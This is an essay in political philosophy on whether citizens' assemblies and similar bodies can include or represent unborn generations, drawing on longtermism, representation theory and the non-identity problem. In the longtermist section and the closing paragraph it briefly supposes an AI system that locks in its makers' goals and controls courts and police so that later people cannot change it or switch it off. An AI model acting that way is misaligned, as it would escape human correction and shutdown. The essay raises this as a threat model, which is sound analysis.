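# Why present-day deliberative bodies cannot include future generations

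## Who sits in deliberative bodies, and whom longtermists count

A deliberative body is a group of people who hear evidence on a public question, exchange reasons about it, and then make a recommendation or a decision. Examples include citizens' assemblies on climate policy and less formal groups of residents, patients and campaigners who examine official claims about a health hazard. Their members are all living people, but many of the questions they consider, such as where to store nuclear waste, how to prepare for rising seas, and what limits to put on artificial intelligence, mostly concern people who do not exist yet. Political theorists disagree about whether a democracy owes such people a voice, and how it could give them one. Longtermism, a position in moral philosophy, has made that disagreement more important, because longtermists hold that people of the far future matter as much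 as the living and will probably outnumber them many times over.

### How a mini-public works

The main modern form of deliberative body is the mini-public, whose organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' panels are both mini-publics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted 716 of them in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Of the 148 most recent, 60 dealt with the environment. Germany has held over 400, and 58 began or ended there in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026), a summary of a count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie.

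Organisers fill the seats in two stages (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, 2021). They first invite thousands of people at random, and those who are willing form a pool of volunteers. Then they hold a second lottery within the pool, under quotas for traits such as gender, age and education. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how Britain could reach net zero emissions, sent out 30,000 invitations to fill 110 seats. Only 1,727 people volunteered (Equality by Lot, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2021). About 80 percent of the British population lives in towns and cities, so the organisers reserved 88 seats for urban residents and 22 for rural ones (Scientific American, *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*).

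Organisers set quotas because volunteers are a skewed sample. Graduates, for instance, are more likely to accept invitations. Quotas make the odds unequal, because volunteers from underrepresented groups must get a better chance than those from overrepresented ones. With 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats, a plain lottery would give each person a 6.4 percent chance. Flanigan and colleagues found that the selection algorithm then in wide use gave some volunteers in a pool of that size a chance of 0.03 percent or less. Their own algorithm raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent, and several organisations have since adopted it. These efforts spread chances more fairly among people who can answer an invitation, but someone who will be born in 2080 has no chance of selection and does not appear in the census figures organisers use to set quotas.

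Once selected, members follow a fairly settled procedure, which Chwalisz describes for the OECD in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*. The commissioning public authority poses a neutral question in plain language, and a team independent of the authority runs the meetings. Members hear from a range of experts and advocates, some of whom they choose themselves. They alternate between small groups and full sessions, with trained facilitators, for at least four full days. They decide the final wording of their recommendations, and the authority publicly commits to respond to or act on these recommendations. It can usually still reject them, but their effect can be large. Flanigan and colleagues credit two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

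A country that already has elections and expert committees still has three reasons to convene citizens chosen by lot. The first is fairness. An equal chance of selection gives every citizen the same claim to a share in public power, and some political theorists consider this the best argument for choosing by lot. The second is that, according to the OECD, people will more readily accept a decision if citizens helped make it, including one that imposes burdens now for benefits much later. The third is that people who live with a problem notice things about it that officials and scientists miss.

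### Post-normal science and the extended peer community

The mathematician Silvio Funtowicz and the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz gave the argument from knowledge its most influential form. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) they described a class of policy problems in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called the science suited to such problems post-normal, in contrast to the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine solving of puzzles by researchers who share a set of assumptions.

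In *Science for a Proper Recovery* (2020), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Ravetz recalled the events that had prompted the idea. One was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sort of disaster that experts had considered almost impossible and that could have had almost unlimited consequences. In others, local people made the discovery. Residents of Love Canal, in New York State, helped trace a cluster of illness to a toxic waste dump, and two mothers in Lyme, Connecticut, identified the tick-borne disease now named after the town.

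Funtowicz and Ravetz sort problems by the uncertainty of the system and the stakes of the decision. When both are low, applied science is enough. When either is moderate, the problem needs a professional, such as a surgeon or an engineer, who exercises judgement on behalf of a client. When either is high, the problem is post-normal. Their example is a coastal city that must prepare for a rising sea. Emissions alter the climate and the climate alters the sea level, and both effects are uncertain, yet the city has to start rebuilding long before the facts are known. It also has to ask its residents for sacrifices, and no calculation can determine which sacrifices are worth making.

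With each step up these scales, more people become competent to judge the work. Specialist colleagues can check pure research. In applied science, the users of a result also have a say in whether it is good enough, and in professional work the client does, despite having no technical training. Funtowicz and Ravetz extend the series to post-normal problems, which they think should be judged by an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue. Its members can usefully assess evidence because its quality depends on its purpose. For example, an average reading for a toxic substance may be accurate, and adequate for a general rule, but hide the peaks that make particular people ill. Members also bring "extended facts", such as anecdotes and informal surveys. To the objection that such people are partial and lack theory, Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge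 and are also biased. They are less sure what to do with activists whom no evidence will move, and they leave it to future methodology to maintain standards.

Funtowicz and Ravetz also insist that their case rests on getting better science, not on a general wish for more democracy. They list "future generations" among the new stakeholders in environmental policy, alongside other species and the planet. A stake qualifies people for the community, but the reason to admit them is the knowledge that tends to come with it. The mothers in Lyme had such knowledge, but people of the twenty-third century have a stake and no knowledge to offer. Funtowicz and Ravetz pass over this difficulty quickly. They expect living people with "a passionate concern for those who cannot plead or vote" to press future generations' case, and they do not say who should choose these advocates or check them.

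### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is the view that positively affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists call it the key priority. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) break the standard argument into three premises.

The first premise is that future people count. Economists routinely give less weight to later income, but most philosophers refuse to give less weight to well-being merely because it comes later. A longtermist may still give less weight to people who might never exist. For this reason, some longtermists look only a few thousand years ahead, and Schmidt and Barrett call them medium longtermists. Full longtermists consider millions or billions of years.

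Longtermists also claim that there may be very many future people. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill point out that a typical species lasts for hundreds of thousands of years and that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions. They conclude that future generations will very probably outnumber the living "by thousands or millions to one". Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves of 10¹⁴ future people if humanity never leaves the Earth, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. Estimates that include space settlement or digital minds run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵. Schmidt and Barrett advise readers to treat all such figures with great caution.

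The third premise is that people alive now can sometimes predictably change how the long-term future goes, by preventing extinction or by steering civilisation onto a better course.

Longtermists usually join the premises by means of expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and 10¹⁴ people would live if humanity survived. The rule then saves 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a vaccination programme certain to save a million living people. This calculation assumes that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short, which some philosophers deny. If the assumption is right, tiny changes in the odds of catastrophe outweigh almost everything else on a government's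 agenda.

Funtowicz and Ravetz developed their approach partly in opposition to calculations that multiply probability by harm. In a 2020 essay, Ravetz repeats their complaint that this is the wrong way to handle improbable disasters in public policy, since a parent or a resident wants to know whether something is safe, and that judgement mixes facts with trust and values. So a panel in their tradition could grant that future people have an enormous stake and still refuse to decide by that calculation alone. Longtermists can partly accommodate this objection, since Schmidt and Barrett define their own position loosely enough to allow decision rules that are averse to risk or ignore very small probabilities.

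Artificial intelligence is a leading case for longtermists because it could affect the far future in both ways. They list it among the possible causes of extinction, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and it might also lock in the course of a civilisation that survives. Schmidt and Barrett describe two routes to lock-in: an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) might become so powerful that the goals its makers gave it persist indefinitely, or a dictatorship might use AI surveillance to make itself permanent. Later generations usually have some power to repair bad policies. For example, a parliament in 2100 can repeal a pension law of 2030. After an extinction nobody would be left to repair anything, and after a lock-in all later generations would live under values that a few people chose in one period.

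### Children, the next generations and the distant future

Public discussion of "future generations" tends to blend three groups of people in quite different positions. For example, the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) acknowledges that those not yet born cannot vote or speak for themselves. It then calls for a seat at the table for the people most affected by long-term decisions, and proposes to meet that need by giving young people more chances to contribute.

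The Commission drew on a mini-public of 150 citizens to prepare the strategy. They met over three weekends in the autumn of 2025 and produced 24 recommendations. The Commission asked them how to balance the interests of "all age groups, including those of future generations", according to its *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*. One third of the members were under 29, as Winzer (2025) notes in *Reflections from the European Citizens’ Panel on Intergenerational Fairness*. But future generations are not an age group, because their members do not yet exist, and a young panel member who worries about rent is speaking about her own interests.

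Living children are the easiest group to include. They have opinions, can talk to a panel or sit on one, and will vote within a few years. Where they are missing, it is because of an age limit that organisers could lower.

People who will be born in the coming decades cannot be consulted, but we can guess much of what they will need, because today's teenagers will raise many of them and share the same cities, debts and climate with them for half a century or more. They are also fairly few by longtermist standards. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, some 6.5 billion people will be born in the next fifty years, which is fewer than are alive now and less than one ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ in the estimate above.

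Nearly all the rest belong to the distant future, so the ratios of thousands or millions to one depend on them. Some present decisions will certainly affect them, since nuclear waste stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years and between 20 and 35 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted today can remain in the air for thousands. It is much harder to say what they will want. *Three Challenges for Long-Term Decision-Making in Democracies* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from including people who cannot take part, and solving one does not solve the other. The paper also counts our own future selves among the absent, which is a useful caution because a panel member who argues for the interests of people in 2060 may be thinking of her own old age.

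A mini-public has standing because its members resemble the population for which they deliberate, and an extended peer community has it because everyone with a stake may join. If longtermists are right about what is at stake in AI, then on their low estimate even a perfectly representative assembly of living people represents only about 0.01% of the people concerned. Better invitations and quotas cannot close that gap. Nor can organisers allocate seats by headcount, because the living would then be entitled to about a hundredth of one seat in an assembly of 110, although only they can hear the evidence and they will have to obey the result first.

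## What inclusion requires, and which parts the unborn cannot do

Organisers who cannot seat future people in proportion to their numbers might still hope to include them in some lesser way. Whether they can depends on what inclusion requires. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, describes how constituents in ordinary politics choose a representative, tell her what they want, and watch how she does the job. Members of a deliberative body also hear evidence and speak for themselves, and they can object when someone misstates their views. Full inclusion therefore involves six acts: learning of the decision, speaking about it, voting on it or consenting to it, appointing a representative, dismissing one, and correcting a false statement made in one's name.

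Suppose a citizens' panel has to advise a government on whether to bury nuclear waste near its border. The decision matters to a farmer in the neighbouring country, a seven-year-old girl in the nearest town, a man with advanced dementia in a nursing home there, and a woman who will be born beside the site in 2150. None of them has a seat on the panel. The table shows what each could do before the panel reports, if the organisers did everything possible to help.

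| Act | Farmer abroad | Girl of seven | Man with dementia | Woman born in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | Yes, in translation | Yes, in simple terms | Perhaps in part | No |
| Speaking about it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, or through wishes he expressed earlier | No |
| Voting or consenting | Yes, if the rules allow it | Not yet in a binding way | Rarely | No |
| Appointing a representative | Yes | In part, though adults usually choose for her | Yes, if he did so before he fell ill | No |
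| Dismissing a representative | Yes | No, but a court can do it for her | No, but a court can do it for him | No |
| Correcting a false statement | Yes | Often | Rarely, but people who know him can | No |

Only rules and distance keep the farmer out. The panel could send him the evidence, hear him by video link and give him a vote. His village could appoint a delegate and recall her if she did badly. If a panel member claimed that nobody across the border minded, he could write to a newspaper to deny it.

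The girl can do some of this now. In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, Setälä (2024) suggests letting minors work out their views among themselves before they join the full deliberative body. Giving all children a vote is harder, because a lower age limit would still leave out infants. Some theorists would therefore give parents extra votes to cast for their children. In *Representing the Future*, Santos Campos (2020) replies that parents would probably not separate their children's interests from their own, so they would vote twice for their own interests. Still, in about eleven years the girl can vote against the politicians who approved the site.

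The man with dementia may never recover his voice, but he once had one, and his family may remember what he thought about nuclear power. The law also lets others act for people in his position. For example, *Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, 2019) reports that India's Supreme Court allows suits on behalf of people who cannot enforce their rights because of incapacity, poverty or ignorance of the law. A newborn baby, or someone in a permanent coma, cannot perform any of the six acts when the decision is made, but a doctor can examine them, and a judge can compare a guardian's claims with their condition and replace the guardian.

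Nobody can examine the woman of 2150. The organisers could seal a letter to her inside the repository, but she would read it more than a century after the panel had voted. She might condemn the decision, and might be able to reverse it, but the people who claimed to speak for her would be dead. Some theorists would count the later approval of the represented in a representative's favour, but a panel cannot use a verdict it does not yet have. Schemes to pay stand-ins by later results have to work around the same delay. Better procedure can remove most of the barriers that exclude the farmer and some of those that exclude the girl and the man, but none of those that exclude her or any other unborn person.

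### Including people and considering their interests

The panel can still take the woman's interests into account. Including her would mean letting her perform at least some of the six acts, but others can consider her interests without her help, much as parents consider a baby's interests when they choose a flat. Setälä uses the political theorist Anne Phillips's distinction between a "politics of presence", in which members of a group take part in person, and a "politics of ideas", in which someone puts forward their concerns. The unborn cannot take part in person, so only a politics of ideas is possible for them.

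Writers who favour proxies sometimes blur this distinction. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in the *Conclusion* to their book on climate policy, hold that proxy representation can practically involve future generations in making law. Their proposals might well make laws better for future people, but would involve only the proxies and those who listen to them.

Santos Campos argues that no one can politically represent the unborn, but that governments can still consider their interests by properly representing living children, who are subject to today's laws and will share many interests with children born later. His argument is strongest for people born in the next few decades. Considering children's interest in good schools does little to help a panel decide how thick the walls of a waste repository should be in ten thousand years.

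Jensen (2015), in *Future generations in democracy*, goes further and argues that consideration is what matters. In his view, the democratic ideal requires impartial deliberation that gives enough weight to the interests of everyone affected. He objects that special representatives violate political equality, may distort deliberation, and undermine the autonomy of the living. On this view, a convenor could instead give ordinary members good evidence about long-term effects and ask them to be fair.

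Setälä points out that nothing guarantees that anyone on a panel will raise the interests of distant generations, and that people feel little sympathy for victims who have no names or faces. A proposal made on behalf of future people is unlikely to have much influence if it would require most members to give something up, and nobody from the future will be there to protest. This is a practical reason to give someone the job of raising those interests. It does not show that she would be a representative, since a barrister or a lobbyist could do the same job.

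Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey start from Hannah Pitkin's classic definition of representation as making present something that is not literally present. Representing people, unlike merely looking after their interests, involves what political theorists call attribution. When Congress passes a law, Americans can say that they have acted through Congress, but a ward does not act through his guardian. On the traditional view, attribution requires authorisation or accountability, along with some match between what representatives do and the interests of the represented. If democracy owes the unborn representation, which is a separate question, an advocate who merely looks after their interests is not enough. Several theorists have therefore tried to show that representation can exist without authorisation or accountability.

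### Representation without authorisation or accountability

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld holds that a person represents a group when the relevant audience accepts her as standing in for it, even if the group had no part in choosing her. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey apply his account to courts. In the *Minors Oposa* case of 1993, children in the Philippines, acting through their parents, asked the Supreme Court to make the government stop issuing logging licences. The court accepted that they could sue for later generations as well as their own. The court's later rules let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental suit on behalf of generations yet unborn. In 2015 a Dutch court heard the Urgenda Foundation's case over the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and took the foundation's stated aim of a more sustainable society as a sign that its interests overlapped with those of future people.

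The unborn need do nothing to meet Rehfeld's condition, because it depends only on whom an audience recognises as their representative, and everyone in that audience is alive now. The audience may even consist of the officials whose decisions the spokesperson is supposed to criticise. Rehfeld also allows the audience to use any rule to decide whom to recognise. Governments often recognise whoever controls another country's army as that country's representative, but this does not show that a general who has seized power speaks for his people's interests.

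The philosopher Anja Karnein wants the rules of recognition to respect certain background norms about how a representative should relate to the represented. In court cases, for instance, judges have looked for some correspondence between the plaintiff's aims and future people's interests. This condition is sensible, but applying it requires knowing those interests, and the audience cannot ask future people what they are. In *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, Rose (2024) uses Rehfeld's account to identify real offices that speak for the future. He acknowledges the account's limits, calling the interests these offices present "construed" because nobody can consult the people who will have them. Rehfeld's account thus describes well how someone gets permission to speak, but it offers little help in judging whether what she says is right.

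Jane Mansbridge's idea of surrogate representation is based on the content of the interests instead. A gay legislator elected by one district may represent gay people across the country because she shares their experience or supports policies they would want. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think the idea extends naturally from people in other districts to people in other centuries. A surrogate for future people could be someone who resembles them, such as a young person, or who is committed to their welfare, such as an environmentalist.

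Neither young people nor environmentalists resemble or understand the people of the distant future very well. Young people will share more years with the next generation than old people will, but this makes no difference to someone born in 2400. The young may reasonably prefer sea walls, which will protect them, to emissions cuts that mostly benefit later people. Studies have also produced conflicting results on whether younger people discount the future more or less than older people. Environmentalists' motivation makes them better candidates to represent future people, but critics object that they are too alike to reflect the variety of future interests.

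Better selection would also not make surrogates accountable to the unborn, even informally. A gay voter in another district cannot vote against his surrogate, but he can write to her, criticise her in public or campaign for her opponent. The unborn can do none of this. Santos Campos objects more generally that resemblance is not representation. A school council may include teachers, parents and pupils, and so be typical of the people around a school, without having any authority to act for the school. He is right that resemblance alone gives nobody a mandate, but it may still be a good reason to listen to someone.

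In the third account, by the philosopher Philip Pettit, representatives are "indicative", meaning that their behaviour is evidence of how the people they represent would behave in their place. For example, nobody tells jurors what verdict to reach, but because they are ordinary people who hear the evidence, their verdict indicates what other ordinary people would have concluded. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey argue that this kind of representation requires a well-defined task, independence from elected politicians, and suitable expertise and motivation. They think that independent offices for future generations can often meet these conditions.

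Pettit's account appeals to anyone who runs a mini-public, because a mini-public represents the living in much this way. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, even prefers a citizens' assembly to a commission of experts as a surrogate for future citizens, because ordinary people are more likely to resemble ordinary people of the future. He concedes that nobody can be sure what those people will be like. This is a serious problem for Pettit's account. Organisers can show that a panel is typical of the living by comparing it with a census or by seeing whether a second panel reaches the same conclusion, but nobody can sample the people of 2400 or check a panel against them. Pettit also assumes that the represented largely accept the standards by which their representatives decide, and the unborn cannot accept or reject them.

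### Spokespeople whom nobody can contradict

Even if one of these accounts succeeds, a danger that Karnein has identified remains. Since future people cannot sack their spokespeople, and their interests are uncertain and varied, someone may find it convenient to present her own agenda as theirs and neglect her duties to the living. *Democracy and Future Generations*, a 2025 essay by Gonzalez-Ricoy on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes this as one of the serious but not intractable problems facing such institutions.

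Appeals to future generations are open to a wide range of abuse. As Setälä notes, people can invoke future generations to support a liveable environment, which almost everyone wants for them, but also to support particular cultural values or the restoration of an empire. When a politician misrepresents farmers, a farmer can say so, but the people of 2150 cannot correct her when she misrepresents them. An opponent can dispute her forecasts and reasoning, but he has no more right to speak for those people than she has.

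Most replies to Karnein look for a substitute for the missing farmer. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey recommend a narrow, clear brief, with scrutiny by parliament, auditors, interest groups and the press. This would expose a stand-in who used the job to promote an unrelated cause. It would be less reliable at exposing one who was too timid, because all the scrutineers are alive now and many would gain from her silence. Scrutiny can also be used to attack a stand-in. When Israel's parliament abolished its commissioner for future generations after one term, the official reason was doubt about the commissioner's legitimacy to represent them. Setälä suspects that the real reason may have been that some of the commissioner's views offended strong present interests.

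Zwarthoed, again following Mansbridge, suggests putting more effort into choosing representatives and less into controlling them. Universities choose professors and parents choose nannies this way, checking competence, honesty and motives carefully at the start because they cannot supervise every hour. But parents see their child every evening and soon learn if they chose badly, whereas those who appoint a spokesperson for people living in 2150 will never find out.

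Jensen raises a further difficulty, which Zwarthoed calls the "Münchhausen problem of motivation", after the baron who claimed he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If living people do not care enough about the future, there is no reason to trust them to choose good representatives for it. If they do care enough, they hardly need the representatives. Zwarthoed answers that hearing someone argue for future people may make the living care more about them. This is plausible, and experiments can test it. But this answer makes the stand-in's value depend on her effect on the audience, which is very different from claiming that future people act through her.

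Thompson wants to create posts whose holders have a duty to look out for future citizens, because research on institutions suggests that a role can change how its occupant thinks and behaves. The requirements of the role would stand in for the absent constituents, but living people would have to write and enforce those requirements.

Setälä's remedy seems the most useful for a deliberative body. She would put several representatives of future generations in the same forum, where they would have to justify their claims to one another and to a varied group of citizens. An ambitious spokesperson would face rivals with the same kind of standing, who could point out that equally sincere people interpret future people's interests differently. Setälä thinks this deliberation can correct misrepresentation, which stems largely from bad information and poor judgement. She is less confident that it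 can correct what she calls negligence, where members understand future people's interests but still put their own first.

### What later people will want

Karnein's worry would matter less if we knew what future people will want, because we could then check a spokesperson's claims. We know some of it. Zwarthoed expects people in very different circumstances to need clean air, safe water and nourishing food. She adds that schools and institutions pass some of our values on to the next generation. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn (2015), in *Why and how should we represent future generations in policymaking?*, propose human rights as the guide. They draw on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who derived rights from what anyone needs in order to act at all.

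These needs are enough to decide easy cases, such as whether to poison a river. But Thompson doubts that we can know whether future people will want national parks, or whether people in the distant future will need renewable fuels. Even where we can predict their interests, we may not be able to predict how a present policy will affect them, and both kinds of uncertainty grow the further ahead we look.

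Knowing future people's basic needs also doesn't settle what a stand-in should do when their preferences and needs diverge. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows her constituents' instructions, from a trustee, who uses her own judgement about their good. The unborn cannot give instructions, so their stand-in can only be a trustee. Karnein finds this troubling if autonomy is among the interests to protect, because respecting someone's autonomy normally means respecting her actual preferences. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* warns that future people will not necessarily be wiser or kinder than we are, and may be more nationalistic or hold values that are very alien to ours. A stand-in who somehow knew that they would hold such values would have to choose between arguing for what they will want and arguing for what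 she thinks is good.

Thompson's "democratic trusteeship" works around this ignorance by protecting later people's ability to decide for themselves. Under it, the living should leave future citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they themselves have now. A more demanding version would require the living to increase that capacity until doing so began to reduce their own control. Trustees need not guess which voting system or energy source people in 2150 will favour; they only have to oppose measures that would leave those people unable to choose. This would give a stand-in clear grounds to oppose the kind of permanent dictatorship that longtermists fear AI could make possible. It offers much less guidance on the waste repository, where every available option may leave democracy intact and the disagreement is about money and risk.

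Even perfect knowledge of future people's opinions would not solve everything, because they will disagree with one another. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* (2015) counts this pluralism among the main obstacles to representing them in public deliberation. In 2150 some people may want to dig up the buried fuel and use it, while their neighbours are glad it is out of reach. People in 2300 may resent both groups. Living people settle such disputes by arguing and voting, and then accept a common spokesperson even if they voted for someone else. The unborn have no procedure for turning their opinions into one position. A panel member who announces what "future generations" want is therefore attributing to them a decision they have not made, even if she has correctly guessed each person's opinion.

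## Whether unborn people have a democratic claim to be represented

Before choosing a representative for future generations, the convenor of a panel on nuclear waste has to decide whether the panel would be defective without one. A panel that excluded women would be defective even if its members treated women fairly, because women have a claim to take part. Excluding people born in 2150 may be the same kind of defect. Or the panel may be complete without them, and the only question is whether its members treat them justly.

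Denying that unborn people have a democratic claim to be represented does not justify neglecting them, as Gosseries (2021) points out in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*. Democratic legitimacy concerns who should have a say, and justice concerns what people owe one another. In 2021 Belgium held a cross-border consultation on postponing the closure of two nuclear reactors at Doel. Someone could deny that democracy entitled people in neighbouring countries to a say and still think that Belgium owed them protection from an accident. Gosseries adds that obligations of justice towards the unborn may matter even more if they have no claim to a say.

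### Who should have a say

A group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and they usually answer it with one of two principles. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say or a representative, and the all-subjected principle holds the same for everyone whom a decision binds or coerces.

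The two principles lead to different answers about the farmer across the border, because radiation could reach his fields but he will never have to obey the waste law. They seem to lead to the same answer about the woman of 2150, since the site may contaminate her water and the law against digging there may still be in force. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, find the all-affected principle in most, if not all, theories of democracy. They use it to argue that the demos, the body of people entitled to take part, includes future generations, which justifies proxies for them.

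Setälä doubts that the all-affected principle can give unborn people a democratic claim to be represented. She argues that it is a principle of justice, whereas democracy is a way for a group to govern itself. The principle also seems to give more weight to people with more at stake, which conflicts with political equality. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts this unequal weighting. He thinks that if democracy is a method of adding up interests, each person's influence should depend on the difference between the best and worst outcomes for that person. A family living beside the waste site would then have more influence than a distant taxpayer.

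### Tännsjö's argument from non-identity

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö sets out an argument that threatens the principle:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part.
4. So the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

Tännsjö rejects two easy solutions. One is to include only the affected people who can attend. But those who can't attend may have the most at stake, and including only the others would bias the result, so it "might be better to include none". The other is to appoint representatives for the unborn, but the unborn could never hold them responsible. He therefore argues against step 2.

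He relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so which people are born. Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other one.

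Suppose the panel approves a cheap, shallow store, and in 2150 it leaks and makes the woman ill. If the panel had chosen a deep one, she would never have existed. So if her life is worth living, she cannot say that the decision left her worse off. The people who would have lived in her place have no complaint either, because they never exist. Tännsjö concludes that political decisions do not affect people several generations ahead in the ordinary sense of "affect", so the principle does not require including them.

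Listeners at conferences objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in safe waste disposal. Tännsjö replies that each of them has reason to be glad of the decision that led to his or her birth. He finds it hard to believe that they share an interest that none of them has individually.

The argument is weaker for people born soon, because a decision takes time to change who meets whom. Tännsjö agrees that in the short run many future people will exist whichever way an individual decision goes. He also accepts that someone who hides a can of poisoned food can harm a stranger who opens it generations later, because hiding the can need not change who is born. He thinks such cases matter little in politics. A panel choosing between two grades of steel for the waste canisters is closer to the poisoned can case than a government choosing a national energy policy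 is, but even a small public decision has more than a century to affect who is alive in 2150.

Tännsjö still believes that careless disposal would be wrong. He is a total utilitarian, so he can call an action wrong because it makes the world worse, even if it wrongs nobody in particular. For decisions about the distant future, he would therefore treat democracy as a way of finding the right answer rather than a way of adding up interests. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 members independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it about 98 percent of the time.

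The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If the members favour themselves so strongly that each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Schmidt and Barrett note that laypeople may not be competent enough to judge what benefits the far future, though experts may not be much better. Tännsjö leaves the design of a body that meets the theorem's conditions for another occasion. Until someone designs one, his argument removes the unborn's claim to a seat but does not show that the living would decide well without them.

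### Rights for whoever is born

Gonzalez-Ricoy, writing on the Blog of the APA, thinks most philosophers believe that the non-identity problem can be overcome. One way is to give rights to future persons as types (human beings as a class) rather than as tokens (particular individuals). In his view, future people will have rights when they are born, and those rights impose responsibilities on us now, even though these people do not exist yet.

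A town that builds a school for the 2040s owes safe stairs to its pupils, whoever they turn out to be. A girl who falls because the stairs are dangerous can complain even if her parents met while building the school and she would not have been born without it. She only needs to claim that the town failed to meet a standard it owed to anyone in her position, not that she would otherwise have been better off.

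This reply works well for minimum standards, such as safe water, but helps less when every option meets the standard and the panel has to decide how much more to spend. It also does not fully restore future people's claim to a say. Tännsjö concedes that if we did affect future people straightforwardly, the all-affected principle would be in deep trouble, because it would demand the impossible. A convenor who accepts the types reply can therefore use it to justify a proxy, but must admit that the panel still falls short of the principle.

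### Beckman's argument from repeal

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman challenges the unborn's claim to representation under the all-subjected principle. In a passage that Gosseries quotes, he argues that a law applies only as long as the government in power affirms it. People in 2150 can change our waste law if they dislike it, so if they keep it, they presumably want to. "Only the future can enforce the law on the future", he writes. On this view, we do not rule later people, so legitimacy does not require us to give them a say.

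To test whether living people rule future ones, Gosseries compares later generations with foreign countries. A state can make and enforce laws about what people do abroad. France, for instance, applies parts of its criminal code to its nationals wherever they are, and a state can punish an offender who returns or seize a house he owns at home. A generation cannot enforce its laws on later ones in these ways, because offenders cannot travel back in time and its police cannot travel forward. If Armenian law now required a special commemoration of the genocide in 2215, and Armenians abolished the requirement in 2114, nobody alive today could make them observe it. Because Gosseries takes ruling to mean both making and enforcing rules, he concludes that we can leave rules to later generations but cannot rule them.

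His conclusion concerns only generations that never overlap. A child born in 2035 will grow up under laws that people alive today made and will still enforce. Like today's children, she will have to obey laws before she can vote on them.

According to Beckman's *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025), Gosseries later held instead that present decisions do govern future people. Beckman replies that imposing a burden on people is neither sufficient nor necessary for governing them. A factory that pollutes a village downstream, for example, burdens the villagers without governing them. He thinks de facto authority matters more. A body has it when people treat its commands as binding, and he considers it unlikely that one generation will ever have such authority over another. But he also argues that claims to represent people can sometimes be democratically legitimate without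 authorisation. On his view, then, a convenor may be free to include a proxy but has no democratic duty to do so.

### Decisions that nobody can repeal

Beckman's argument depends on later people's freedom to change what we leave them. Constitutions limit that freedom, and Thomas Jefferson wanted each one to lapse unless a majority re-enacted it every 19 years. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, objects that citizens who came of age just after a vote would still live under laws they had not consented to. But even a constitution that is hard to amend leaves later people some power over it.

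Later generations can repeal a law but may be unable to undo its effects. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a climate law that allowed so much emission before 2030 that it left few options afterwards. The court found that these allowances already had an effect resembling interference with the complainants' future freedom, and that this effect was legal as well as factual. Gosseries leaves open whether such an effect amounts to ruling the future. The complainants were alive, so the case did not show that people born in 2150 have a claim to a say.

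A decision that leads to human extinction is the clearest example of one that nobody can repeal, but it does not support the unborn's claim to representation. The all-subjected principle would give no future person a complaint, because no future people would exist for the living to rule. The case against extinction has to rest on the interests of the living, or on a moral view on which a future without people is a loss.

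An AI system that entrenched one set of values would be a much better counterexample. Suppose a government gives such a system control of its courts and police, and people in 2300 can neither change its goals nor switch it off. Because they cannot repeal its rules, their failure to do so would not show that they want them. The founders would also have overcome the obstacle in Gosseries's argument, because their means of enforcement would outlast them. Beckman could answer that the system would be governing, not its founders. But if it could only carry out the founders' rules, they would still rule through it, as a king rules through his soldiers.

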